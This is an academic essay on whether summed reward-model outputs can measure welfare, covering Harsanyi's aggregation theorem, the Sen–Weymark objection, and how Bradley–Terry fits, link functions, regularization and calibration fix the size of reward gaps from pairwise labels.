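Adding the rewards always ranks options the same way as multiplying their exponentials, so someone who knew only the exponentials could describe either procedure as multiplying utilities. But adding the exponentials can reverse the ranking. If the rewards and their exponentials represent the raters' preferences equally well, we need some other reason to add the rewards rather than the exponentials.

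*Measurement-Theoretic Foundations of Preference Aggregation Logic for Weighted Utilitarianism* (Suzuki, 2013) gives Weymark's explanation of this reversal. A sum compares two options by adding up each person's gain or loss in moving from one to the other, so it is meaningful only if the sizes of those gains and losses are meaningful. On the original scale, rater 1 gains 1 from having A instead of B, and rater 2 loses 1.2. On the exponential scale, rater 1 gains 4.67 and rater 2 loses 2.32.

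The exponential scale lacks the averaging property that sets VNM utilities apart. Rater 1's expected utility for an even chance of A or B is 1.5, so the gamble's value on the exponential scale is 4.48, but the average of the values of A and B on that scale is 5.05. Weymark regards the averaging property as convenient rather than meaningful.

One can accept either objection without the other. Someone who thinks choices between gambles reveal a real quantity, such as strength of desire, can reject Weymark's reminder and still share Sen's doubt that this quantity is welfare. Someone who thinks welfare is only ordinal has no cardinal welfare to compare with VNM utility, but still has to explain why anyone should add these particular numbers.

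### Mixing lotteries

Broome and another philosopher, Mathias Risse, argued that Weymark had left out part of the theory. Besides a ranking of lotteries, it contains an operation that combines them. Given lotteries x and y and a probability λ, the operation, written xλy, produces the lottery that yields x with probability λ and y otherwise. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) state three rules for it:

- Mixing x with y at probability 1 gives x.
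- Mixing x with y at probability λ gives the same result as mixing y with x at probability 1 − λ.
- Mixing x with y at probability λ, and then mixing the result with y at probability μ, gives the same result as mixing x with y at probability λμ.

Weymark answers Broome in an early version of *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*. He summarizes Broome as arguing that a preference relation doesn't completely describe a person's preferences, and that the mixing operation is what makes the theory cardinal.

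Length shows why an operation might make such a difference. If we can only put rods in order of length, we have an ordinal scale. If we can also lay them end to end, we can find that one rod is as long as three copies of another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report Broome's comparison between lotteries and a pair of scales. If an even chance of a banana or a coconut is exactly as good for someone as an apple, that is like a banana and a coconut in one pan balancing two identical apples in the other. The natural conclusion is that the apple is halfway between the banana and the coconut in how good it is for that person.

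Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had ignored this feature of expected utility theory. He denies that it provides a "normatively compelling justification" for cardinal utility, and the paper's early version claims that the original objection extends to the fuller theory. The exponential scale shows how it can. On the usual scale, the utility of a mixture is an average:

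U(xλy) = λU(x) + (1 − λ)U(y).

On the exponential scale, the number for a mixture is a weighted geometric mean:

v(xλy) = v(x)^λ × v(y)^(1 − λ).

Rater 1's value for an even chance of A or B is √(7.39 × 2.72), or 4.48, as before. Both formulas correctly describe the ranking and the mixing operation. We have the same freedom in measuring length, since we could label every rod with the exponential of its length and multiply the labels when we lay rods end to end.

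So the mixing operation doesn't force us to use averages. Broome and Risse do establish, however, that the usual scale and the exponential scale agree about which outcome is exactly as good for rater 1 as an even chance of A or B, because that is a fact about the rater's preferences. The arbitrary step comes later, when we decide that this outcome's benefit to the rater is halfway between the benefits of A and B. Weymark's reminder then becomes Sen's point, because the question is whether an outcome halfway between A and B in the rater's preferences over gambles is also halfway between them in welfare.

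Suzuki defends Harsanyi by adding two assumptions, Bernoulli's Hypothesis and agreement about probabilities, and concludes that only affine transformations of utility are permissible. But Suzuki's formal version of the hypothesis simply requires the number for a mixture to be the average of the numbers for its parts. Weymark objected that nothing justifies this requirement, so Suzuki can't answer him by assuming it.

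### An axiom about strength of preference

Mongin proposed a direct link between gambles and welfare in 2002. As Fleurbaey and Mongin explain it, the proposal adds a second kind of preference. As well as ranking outcomes, a person compares the differences between them, and might judge, for instance, that A is better than B by more than B is better than C. Let u* be a scale that represents these judgements, and let u be the person's VNM utility. A connecting axiom then implies that, for any four outcomes x, y, z and w,

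½u(x) + ½u(y) ≥ ½u(z) + ½u(w) if and only if u*(x) − u*(z) ≥ u*(w) − u*(y).

Suppose one coin toss gives x on heads and y on tails, and another gives z on heads and w on tails. Switching from the second toss to the first replaces z with x on heads and w with y on tails. The condition requires a person to find the first toss at least as good as the second exactly when the improvement from z to x is at least as large as the loss from w to y.

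A rater whose VNM utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0 prefers B to an even chance of A or C. The axiom then implies that moving from C to B improves things more for the rater than moving from B to A. If there are enough outcomes, the axiom also implies that an outcome halfway between two others on the u scale is halfway between them on the u* scale, and an increasing function that preserves all halfway points is a straight line. VNM utility would then be a positive affine transformation of u*, and Harsanyi could answer both objections if u* measures welfare.

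The axiom comes very close to assuming the conclusion, which is why Fleurbaey and Mongin call it question-begging. Sen's point was that someone could sincerely judge the two steps equal and still refuse the toss because they dislike risk, and the axiom rules out such a person without an argument.

They add that most economists treat preference as purely ordinal because they connect it closely with choice. They find no evidence that Harsanyi meant to use any other notion of preference. Weymark finds a similar addition in a second proposal by Broome, which requires a strength-of-preference relation on top of the axioms of expected utility.

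### A utilitarian who also ranks lotteries

Fleurbaey and Mongin therefore try to derive the link instead of assuming it. They begin with what Sen said was missing, an independent concept of welfare. Each person i has a welfare index u*ᵢ, and an imagined classical utilitarian ranks outcomes that involve no risk by the total u*₁ + … + u*ₙ. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The outcomes are ways of distributing goods among people, and they form a connected set, so one can move continuously from any outcome to any other.
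- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the VNM axioms and is continuous.
- The welfare indices are continuous too.
- People's welfare levels can vary independently of one another. More exactly, the possible lists of welfare levels fill a connected region with as many dimensions as there are people.
- Each person's welfare index ranks the riskless outcomes in the same order as the person does.
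- The utilitarian's ranking of riskless outcomes can be extended to lotteries in a way that obeys the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference.

The fifth assumption requires only that welfare and VNM utility give the same ordering, so it allows one to be the square root of the other. The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which Fleurbaey and Mongin call Assumption H.

The proof applies Harsanyi's theorem to the utilitarian. If zero points are chosen suitably, her VNM utility for riskless outcomes is a weighted sum, b₁u₁ + … + bₙuₙ, of people's VNM utilities. But she also ranks these outcomes by total welfare, so the weighted sum must be some increasing function f of that total. Each person's VNM utility is likewise an increasing function fᵢ of that person's welfare. Writing zᵢ for person i's welfare level, we get

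f(z₁ + … + zₙ) = b₁f₁(z₁) + … + bₙfₙ(zₙ).

The earlier argument that only straight-line changes of scale are harmless applies here too. Shifting welfare from one person to another leaves the total unchanged, so equal steps in welfare must produce equal steps in VNM utility, and each fᵢ is a straight line. Fleurbaey and Mongin rely on Rado and Baker's (1987) theorem about such equations, which holds even when some combinations of welfare levels are impossible.

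It follows that each welfare index is itself a VNM utility function. Applying Harsanyi's theorem a second time then shows that any other observer whose ranking obeys the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference must rank riskless outcomes by a₁u*₁ + … + aₙu*ₙ. If she also accepts strict Pareto, all the weights are positive. The weights can still be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin admit is a weakness from a utilitarian's point of view. They consider the question of measurement more important, and think they have answered it without relying on any single assumption that would settle it by itself.

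Given the other assumptions, Assumption H holds exactly when every person's VNM utility is a positive affine transformation of their welfare, so it fails whenever Sen's doubt is justified. It fails, for example, for the two people whose VNM utility is the square root of their welfare. A classical utilitarian is indifferent between welfare levels of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). By Harsanyi's theorem, any extension that satisfies H must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the two square roots. Indifference between the first two outcomes requires equal weights, but equal weights rank (5, 5) above both, so no such extension exists.

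Sen could press this further by asking how a utilitarian should rank lotteries for these two people. The obvious method is to rank them by expected total welfare, which satisfies the VNM axioms. Suppose she can either give both people 4 units of welfare for certain or toss a coin that gives both 16 or both nothing. Each person is indifferent between these options, so Pareto indifference requires her to be indifferent too. But expected total welfare is 8 without the toss and 16 with it, so her concern for total welfare leads her to prefer the toss and violate the Pareto principle.

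Fleurbaey and Mongin allow for this answer. They grant that a critic may reject H by rejecting either the VNM axioms for the observer or the Pareto principle under risk, and they treat both as serious objections. They insist only that a follower of Harsanyi, who applies these conditions to every observer, can't make an exception for a utilitarian one. Their theorem therefore doesn't prove that VNM utility measures welfare, but it does show that anyone who denies this must give up at least one of the classical ranking of riskless outcomes, the VNM axioms and ex ante Pareto.

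The main theorem requires a connected set of alternatives, so it doesn't apply directly to a finite list of responses. Fleurbaey and Mongin also prove a version that allows finite lists, in which the utilitarian ranks lotteries from the start. But this version requires Independent Prospects, so it doesn't cover a single prompt with at least as many raters as responses.

### Whether well-being had a scale at all

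Greaves thinks the dispute rests on a mistaken assumption. Sen's point makes sense only if "well-being" already refers to a definite cardinal quantity, which VNM utility may or may not match. Greaves argues that the word probably didn't refer to anything so definite before decision theory.

Her analogy is a team that has to store cubic packages of different sizes. Everyone knows which of two cubes is bigger. Then someone asks whether a package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the surface area or volume. The ordinary meaning of "big" isn't specific enough to settle which is meant, so the question has no answer until the team chooses one.

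Under the older use of "well-being", people could say which life is better for a person, and that a hundred dollars does more for someone who can barely afford food than for someone comfortably off. But these judgements may fit several cardinal scales. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to choose one by stipulating that differences in well-being are differences in VNM utility. Greaves compares him with textbook writers who define "mass" as either rest mass or relativistic mass, a distinction that Newtonian physicists had no reason to draw. Such a definition is legitimate as long as it makes the old usage more precise without contradicting it.

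On this view, the criticism of Harsanyi is a "semantic storm in a teacup". Greaves also rejects the repairs by Mongin and by Fleurbaey and Mongin. Mongin and Fleurbaey introduce a symbol for true well-being and then prove or assume that it matches VNM utility. But if "well-being" has no definite cardinal meaning, the new symbol has none either.

Greaves uses the same idea to explain why Harsanyi and Sen talked past each other. Harsanyi may have believed that a concept needs a measurement procedure, and choices between gambles provide one. Sen was willing to rely on introspection. In an imagined dialogue from 1976, one speaker complains that he can't relate the other's welfare numbers to behaviour, and the other replies that both sets of numbers come from introspection. She rejects both standards. Demanding a separate measurement procedure for every concept would rule out "mass" and "force",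 which physicists can't define independently of each other. Introspection alone can't show that a question has an answer.

Her reply depends on there being no other scale that fits the ordinary meaning of "well-being" better than VNM utility does. Greaves and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss several candidates, most of which have problems of their own:

- Counting just-noticeable steps in pleasure assumes that well-being is pleasure and that every such step is worth the same.
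- A physical quantity, such as the firing rate of certain neurons, might track happiness. Greaves sees no particular reason to think that equal differences in it would matter equally to a person.
- We could ask how many years in a worse state are as good as one year in a better one. This assumes that well-being adds up over time, so it can't allow for extra years becoming less valuable as a life gets longer.
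- We could ask how many people in a worse state are as good as one person in a better state. But this assumes that well-being adds up across people, which is what Harsanyi was trying to justify.

I think the strongest rival would be a ranking of exchanges, in which we judge whether swapping y for x is a greater improvement than swapping w for z.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this the most general method because it places no substantive constraints on comparisons of well-being. If people can make such judgements consistently, a cardinal scale exists that doesn't depend on gambles, and Sen's question has an answer.

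Another drawback of Harsanyi's stipulation is that it makes it impossible to be averse to risk in one's own well-being. If someone prefers a middling outcome to an even chance of a better or a worse one, then by definition the middling outcome gives them more than the average well-being of the other two. Yet we seem to understand a patient who says that an operation would do her more good on average but that she doesn't want to take the chance. If remarks like hers were already true in the ordinary sense of "well-being", the stipulation changes that sense instead of making it more precise. Greaves offers her view of the word's meaning only tentatively.

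### What the objection means for reward models

Whether the Sen–Weymark objection affects a developer who adds up reward models depends on what the developer claims to achieve.

A developer might want only a consistent objective that respects unanimity, so that the system's ranking of lotteries over responses obeys the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. If the rewards are VNM utilities, Harsanyi's theorem implies that this objective is a weighted sum of them. Sen's objection doesn't apply, because the developer makes no claim about welfare. Harsanyi's remark about camouflage was a poor answer to Sen, but it suits this developer, who cares about which ranking the system follows, not what the numbers are called.

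Weymark's reminder doesn't undermine the objective either. The developer can write the sum of rewards as a product of exponentials, and B still beats A. Adding the exponentials is a different matter, because it changes the ranking and breaks one of the developer's own conditions. There are two ways to apply that rule to lotteries:

- The developer could take the exponential of each rater's expected reward and then add. A scores 8.39 and B scores 6.04, but a 25 per cent chance of A, with B otherwise, scores only 5.95. Replacing some of the chance of B with a chance of the better response makes the lottery worse, which violates independence.
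- The developer could add the exponentials for each response and then take the average. An even chance of A or B scores 7.21. A third response that rater 1 values at 1.5 and rater 2 at 0.6 scores 6.30. Both raters are indifferent between this response and the even chance, but the developer isn't, which violates Pareto indifference.

Weymark is right that the sum of the rewards and the product of their exponentials describe the same ranking, but they are not interchangeable as training targets, because training also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, β is 1 and training reaches the optimum, a model trained on the sum produces B about 55 per cent of the time. A model trained on the product does so about 84 per cent of the time.

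A developer who claims to maximise the raters' total welfare is in a weaker position. Suppose the raters' welfare levels are the exponentials of their VNM utilities, so that both raters are averse to risk in their own welfare. Then A produces more total welfare than B, 8.39 against 6.04, but the sum of rewards selects B. The developer could not detect this mistake from the raters' choices, even choices between gambles, because those choices fit the developer's claim equally well. Summing the exponentials instead would give the right total for each response, but the developer would then have to give up independence or Pareto indifference.

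This developer needs a premise that connects VNM utility with welfare, such as Bernoulli's Hypothesis or Mongin's axiom. Greaves's stipulation would also work, but then "the system maximises total welfare" means only that it maximises a sum of utilities derived from preferences between gambles, in whatever units the developer has chosen. Users are likely to think the claim means more than that.

Even these premises may not be enough, because the replies to Sen start from rankings that already reflect what is better for each person. Fleurbaey and Mongin assume that a person's preferences and welfare rank outcomes in the same order. Greaves interprets each person's ranking as a ranking of what is better for that person. Raters may have no personal stake in the answers they compare, so a reward model can accurately represent a rater's judgement of the answers and still not rank them by the rater's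 welfare.

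## What pairwise comparisons reveal about one rater's utilities

Harsanyi's theorem starts from rankings of lotteries, but developers fit reward models to pairwise labels. A single label is ordinal data, but that description is less accurate for a long series of labels. If two raters each compare A and B a hundred times, one might choose A 55 times and the other 99 times. Both rank A over B, so the frequencies contain information that the rankings don't.

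Choice frequencies are useful only if people sometimes answer the same question differently, and people do. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, describes an experiment by Schmidt and Neugebauer in which 24 people made the same 28 choices between gambles on three consecutive days. They contradicted their earlier answers at significant rates, even though they could report indifference.

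### From frequencies to differences in reward

Written out in full, the Bradley–Terry model is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

This formula follows if a rater's impression of each response is its reward plus random noise, and the rater picks whichever response makes the better impression. Halpern and colleagues note that the logistic curve σ corresponds to noise with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve.

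The developer can't observe the rewards, so she looks for the ones that make the rater's labels most probable. This means minimising the loss

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))),

where the sum runs over all the labels, y⁺ is the response that the rater chose and y⁻ is the other one. A label adds almost nothing to the loss if the chosen response has a much higher reward, and a lot if it has a much lower one.

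Suppose the developer somehow knows that a rater chooses A over B with probability p. If the model puts a gap of d between the two rewards, the average loss per label is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

The slope of this expression is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. Solving for d gives

d = log(p/(1 − p)),

which is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. A probability of 50 per cent gives a gap of 0, 73.1 per cent gives a gap of 1 and 88.1 per cent gives a gap of 2. The probabilities therefore fix every difference in reward exactly. Only an additive constant remains free, and *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a survey, lists two common ways to remove it: make the rewards sum to zero, or set one response's reward to zero.

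This is more than a cardinal scale provides. The formula fixes the noise scale, so doubling the rewards changes the predicted probabilities. If we let the noise scale vary, as we must when comparing raters who differ in consistency, we can multiply the rewards and the noise scale by the same positive number without changing the probabilities.

The calculation used the logistic formula as well as the choices, however.

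### How much the link function contributes

Bradley–Terry is one member of a family of models in which the probability of choosing A is F(r(A) − r(B)). The link function F can be any increasing function with F(t) = 1 − F(−t), which ensures that the probabilities of the two possible choices add up to 1. If the noise follows a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution, F is the cumulative normal curve. The two links translate the same probabilities into different gaps:

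| Probability of choosing the better response | Gap with the logistic link | Gap with the normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 88.1% | 2.00 | 1.18 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 3.72 |

The two links give utilities in different units, so only the ratios between gaps can be compared across them. The second gap is about twice the first under either link. The third gap is 9.2 times the first under the logistic link but only 6.0 times the first under the normal one. The choice of link therefore matters much more for near-certain comparisons than for close ones.

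The choice of link function can change which response has the highest sum. Suppose a rater chooses A over B 73.1 per cent of the time and B over C 99.99 per cent of the time. If we rescale the rewards so that A gets 1 and C gets 0, B gets 0.90 under the logistic link and 0.86 under the normal one. In the earlier example with two raters who had opposite rankings, B won whenever their values for it added up to more than 1. If the second rater values B at 0.12, B wins under the logistic link, with 1.02, and loses under the normal one, with 0.98.

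The link is an empirical assumption that we can test in principle, but testing it on one rater is impractical. Suppose a rater chooses A over B 73.1 per cent of the time and B over C 88.1 per cent of the time. Under the logistic link, the utility gaps are 1 and 2, so the gap between A and C is 3, and the rater should choose A over C 95.3 per cent of the time. Under the normal link, the gaps add up to 1.80, which implies 96.4 per cent. Telling these predictions apart would take about 2,700 repeated choices between A and C, even if we already knew the other two probabilities exactly. This figure allows a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting the logistic link and a 20 per cent chance of missing the difference. No rater would make that many choices, and the later answers would probably come from memory.

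The logistic link is a sensible default for developers because, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model*, it gives the most random (highest-entropy) choice probabilities consistent with each option's average score. The survey compares the link's role to that of the normal distribution elsewhere in statistics. This property isn't evidence about how raters behave.

The whole family also assumes that differences in utility determine the probabilities. *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I* (Ryan, 2016) considers models in which the probability of choosing A over B depends on the two utilities in some other way, rising with A's and falling with B's. Any increasing transformation of the utilities then fits the choices equally well, once we adjust the formula to match, so the scale is only ordinal even though the data are probabilities.

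The Bradley–Terry model also has a second form of this kind. If we define a response's strength as the exponential of its reward, the probability of choosing A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Strengths of 2.72 and 1 give 73.1 per cent, as do rewards of 1 and 0. So Weymark's objection about expected utility applies to choice probabilities too. The rater's choices give the developer no reason to add rewards rather than strengths, and we have seen that adding exponentials can reverse a ranking.

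*Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) calls a utility function "absolutely cardinal" if only positive affine transformations of it are permissible, and "relatively cardinal" if this holds only within a chosen format of representation. It classifies VNM utility as relatively cardinal because its format is the expected value. Bradley–Terry rewards are relatively cardinal in the same sense, and their format is the difference between rewards.

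### Debreu's theorem

In 1958 the economist Gerard Debreu showed, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, that we can keep the difference format without assuming a particular link. Write P(a, b) for the probability that a rater chooses a over b. In Ryan's statement of the theorem, the probabilities must meet these conditions:

- The rater always chooses one of the two, so P(a, b) = 1 − P(b, a).
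- The quadruple condition: P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) if and only if P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).
- Solvability: if P(a, b) ≥ π ≥ P(a, c) for some π strictly between 0 and 1, then there is an option e with P(a, e) = π.

The quadruple condition follows from the difference format. If larger differences in utility produce higher probabilities, the first inequality means that u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). Rearranging gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), which is the second inequality.

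Debreu proved that under these conditions there is a utility function u such that P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). This function is cardinal. If we set the utility of response A at 1 and response C at 0, and the rater chooses A over B exactly as often as B over C, then B's utility must be 0.5, whatever the link is. We can then look for a response halfway between A and B, and so on, until we have marked out the scale as finely as we like. With the utilities fixed, we can then estimate the link from how often the rater chooses each response.

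In 1935 the economist R. G. D. Allen, quoted by Baccelli and Mongin, argued that people's choices could not express comparisons of preference intensity, which only introspection or questioning could support. The theorem answers this objection by using choice frequencies, which do rank differences in utility if we accept frequency as a sign of intensity. Köbberling's *Strength of preference and cardinal utility* (2006) derives cardinal utility from rankings of differences in general and shows that the earlier derivations are special cases.

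Solvability is the hardest condition to meet in practice, because it requires enough options to produce any intermediate choice probability. Ryan notes that the quadruple condition is not sufficient without it. With only three responses, a developer can narrow a rater's utilities only to a range. If a rater chooses A over B 73.1 per cent of the time and B over C 88.1 per cent of the time, the utility gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B, so B is above 0.5 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. Any value between 0.5 and 1 fits some link function. The frequencies therefore rule out a value of 0.36 for B, but they can't distinguish 0.6 from 0.9.

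The difference format can also be wrong. Suppose A* is a copy of response A with one spelling mistake. A careful rater chooses A over A* 99 per cent of the time, because the choice involves no trade-off. The same rater chooses A over a very different response B 60 per cent of the time. Bradley–Terry then implies that the rater will choose A* over B only 1.5 per cent of the time, which is implausible when A* differs from A by one spelling mistake. A different link won't help, because the rater chooses A over A* more often than A over B, so any model in which each response has a single utility must place A* below B.

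Ryan acknowledges that models such as Bradley–Terry have a major limitation, because people very rarely choose an option that is plainly worse in some respect and better in none, however small the difference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise the problem for language models, comparing a response that corrects an obvious spelling error with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Raters would choose either correction nearly every time, so Bradley–Terry treats the two as equally important. Experimenters often leave out pairs in which one option is plainly dominated, and a developer could likewise drop pairs of nearly identical responses from the training data. That would deal with the spelling error but not the medical advice, where raters' near-unanimous choice shows that the gap is large but not how large.

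### When a rater labels each pair once

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the probabilities. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real preference datasets usually contain only one comparison between any two responses to a prompt, and one label can't show how often the rater would have made the same choice.

Suppose a rater sees three pairs once each and chooses A over B, B over C and A over C. If the developer sets the reward gaps between A and B and between B and C to 1 each, the total loss is 0.75. With gaps of 5 it is 0.013, and with gaps of 10 it is 0.00009. Larger gaps always fit better, so there is no best set of rewards, and an optimiser that ran forever would push the rewards apart without limit.

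This happens whenever a rater is perfectly consistent. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, cites the classical condition for the maximum-likelihood rewards to be determined up to a constant. If each comparison is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, the condition is that a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. A consistent rater's arrows only go from better responses to worse ones, so no path leads from the worst response back to the best. If the rater contradicts themselves once, choosing C over A when shown the pair again, the condition holds and both gaps fall from infinity to 0.42.

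In practice, developers stop training after a limited time or add a penalty on large rewards. Early stopping makes the size of the gaps depend on the length of training. If the developer adjusts the three rewards in small fixed steps, then late in training each doubling of the number of steps adds about 0.7 to each gap. With a squared penalty, she minimises the loss plus λ times the sum of the squared rewards, and the gaps depend on λ:

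| Penalty λ | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Predicted chance of choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 0 | −1.35 | 79% |
| 0.01 | 2.86 | 0 | −2.86 | 95% |
| 0.001 | 4.67 | 0 | −4.67 | 99% |

The labels are the same in every row, so the developer's choice of λ determines whether the model describes a hesitant rater or a nearly infallible one.

The two gaps in each row must be equal. Reversing the ranking and the signs of the rewards gives the same problem, so its only solution must be symmetrical. B therefore ends up halfway between A and C whether the rater thinks B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C.

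A sum of such rewards can't show whether a compromise is the best or the worst response. In the earlier example of two raters with opposite rankings, B came first when both valued it at 0.6 and last when both valued it at 0.36. If each rater labels every pair once, in line with these values, the fitted rewards are the same in both cases. With λ at 0.1, they are 1.35, 0 and −1.35 for the first rater and the reverse for the second. All three responses then total 0, so they tie in both cases.

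The gaps can differ for reasons unrelated to the rater's feelings. If the developer happens to show the pair A and B twice, and the rater answers the same way both times, the gaps with λ = 0.1 become 1.83 between A and B and 1.19 between B and C. The second answer is some evidence that the rater is sure about A and B, but the rater might have been just as sure about B and C, which the developer showed only once.

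Whitfill and Slocum prove that, even if every pairwise label correctly reports which response is better, no training procedure that relies only on such labels can always select the language model its developer would prefer among those it could produce, however many labels it receives. In their example, one model corrects a serious medical error, a gain worth 100, and the other makes small improvements worth 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. The theorem concerns only the developer's preferences, so the problem arises even when raters don't disagree. The theorem doesn't cover repeated noisy choices, which Whitfill and Slocum argue against separately, using the spelling example and the lack of repetition in real data.

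### What shared features add

A reward model computes the reward from features of the text, whereas the examples above fit a separate number to each response. Labels on one pair therefore affect the rewards of other responses with similar features. This adds a good deal of information, some of it cardinal.

Suppose a rater's reward depends only on a response's length and the number of correct facts in it. Each correct fact adds k, and each extra line subtracts 1. The rater accepts two extra lines for one more correct fact but refuses three, so k is between 2 and 3. Among three new responses, A has three more correct facts than C and is equally long, while B has one more correct fact than C and is two lines shorter. A's reward is therefore 3k higher than C's, and B's is k + 2 higher. On a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, B must be between 0.56 and 0.67. The rater's two comparisons narrowed down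 B's position, although neither involved A, B or C and neither was repeated.

Here the cardinality comes from the additive form of the reward, which assumes that a third correct fact is worth as much as the first, and that a fact is worth the same in a long answer as in a short one. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013), a reprint of a 1960 paper, treats this route to cardinal utility alongside uncertain objects of choice, such as lotteries, and uncertain acts of choice, such as the rater's. The utility is again cardinal only relative to an assumption, in this case additivity, because a consistent rater whose true utility was the exponential of the additive reward would give exactly the same labels.

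The labels in this example also don't determine the unit of utility, because multiplying both feature weights by 10 would not change any of the rater's choices. *The Sign Estimator* uses data from many users to estimate the average user's feature weights, also only up to a positive multiple. Changing that multiple affects training in the same way as changing β.

Real reward models use many features that don't have obvious meanings. Park and colleagues start from a pre-trained language model's internal representation of a text, which is a long list of numbers. They compress it to a much shorter list that all raters share, and give each rater a personal set of weights on that list. All the raters' comparisons together determine the compression, so one rater's comparisons only have to determine that rater's weights. To prove that this works, they assume that every rater's true reward has exactly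 this form, and that the raters differ enough for their weights to cover all the directions in the shorter list. If a rater cares about something that the shorter list leaves out, more comparisons from that rater won't reveal it.

Without compression, the features can make the problem of infinite gaps worse. Suppose a developer fits 4,000 weights to 300 of a rater's labels. Unless the pairs are related in a special way, some set of weights reproduces every label, even if the rater answered by tossing a coin. Scaling up those weights always improves the fit, so the penalty or the stopping time determines the size of the gaps, as with the three responses.

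Features also can't put the utilities of two items on a common scale if the rater has never compared those items, even indirectly. According to *ResponseRank*, utilities are comparable only between items or features linked by similar training comparisons. If a rater compares code with code and poems with poems, but never code with poems, the data can't show how the reward of a program compares with the reward of a poem. This is harmless as long as the system only has to choose among responses to one prompt.

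### Whether fitted gaps have the right size

The usual test of a reward model is whether it gives the higher reward to the response people preferred in pairs it has not seen. This test does not measure the size of the gaps between rewards, because any increasing transformation of the rewards gets the same score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) distinguishes the question of which reward a dataset produces from the question of whether a high reward leads to good results when a developer uses that reward to train a language model. A reward model can lead to good results even if the gaps between its rewards have no precise meaning.

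Calibration is a better test, and it doesn't require asking the rater the same question repeatedly. The developer collects many new pairs for which the model predicts a reward gap of about 1 and checks whether the rater chooses the higher-reward response about 73 per cent of the time. If the rater does so 90 per cent of the time, the gaps are too small, and the developer can scale up all the rewards by a constant. This removes much of the arbitrariness from the penalty and the stopping time.

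This test still checks only averages. Suppose that the rater would choose the higher-reward response 96.2 per cent of the time for half of these pairs, and would choose at random for the other half. The overall rate is 73.1 per cent, so the model passes, even though it assigns a logistic gap of 1 to both groups when the correct gaps are 3.2 and 0. Only repeated comparisons of the same pairs, or features that distinguish the two groups, would expose the error.

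Whitfill and Slocum asked more directly about strength of preference. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 judgements of how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace the worse response with the better one. In one randomly chosen high-value example, the choice was between a full answer to a question about data structures and a reply that contained only a spreadsheet error message. In a low-value example, it was between two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family". The labelers reported that each judgement took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison.

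The researchers then trained one model on these amounts and another on the plain choices, using a method that trains the language model directly and treats its changes in probability as rewards. On pairs that neither model had seen, the first model's squared error in predicting the amounts was about 56 per cent lower. The errors should have been similar if training on plain choices had captured strength of preference, so this is fairly good evidence that stated strength contains information that single labels lack. It is weaker evidence about the size of the second model's error, since the first model had learned to predict these amounts. Squared error also increases when a model uses the wrong unit, and plain choices contain no information about money, so rescaling the second model's rewards before the comparison may remove part of the difference.

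Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts, after they adjusted for each labeler's spread, cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution and have thinner tails. They take this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. I find it less convincing, because the logistic assumption concerns how a rater's choices vary on a given pair. It does not restrict how large the differences are across thousands of unrelated pairs, since that depends on which pairs are in the dataset.

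Park and colleagues' theory leaves the number of labels needed from each rater to train an individual reward model as a variable. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers gave about 5,000 judgements each if they shared the work equally, but those were spread over different pairs. If a rater answered the same question repeatedly, estimating a logistic gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 130 answers. A gap of 9.2 would take about 250,000, because the estimate depends on the rare occasions when the rater chooses the worse response. The gaps that matter most to a sum, between an acceptable answer and a dangerous one, are therefore the hardest to measure, and in practice their estimates depend largely on the link, the features and the penalty.

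Even a perfectly measured utility gap between two responses would reflect only how reliably the rater picks one over the other, which may not match how the rater would choose between gambles.

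## Whether fitted rewards measure preferences over gambles

A language model usually picks its answer at random, from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt. If it gives response A 30 per cent of the time and response B 70 per cent of the time, a user who sends the prompt faces a lottery between A and B. Training ranks such lotteries by their expected reward,

Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y),

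where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy π answers prompt x with response y. This is the formula for expected utility, with the reward in place of a VNM utility. A developer who trains on expected reward therefore assumes that the rewards describe how the rater would choose between gambles, although the rater only ever compared finished responses.

### A gamble that no rater considered

Suppose the fitted rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3. An even chance of A or C has an expected reward of 1.5, so it counts as better than a guaranteed B. But the rater's VNM utilities might be 0, 2 and 3. These give the same ranking of C over B over A, yet the rater prefers B to the gamble, because B has a utility of 2 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.5.

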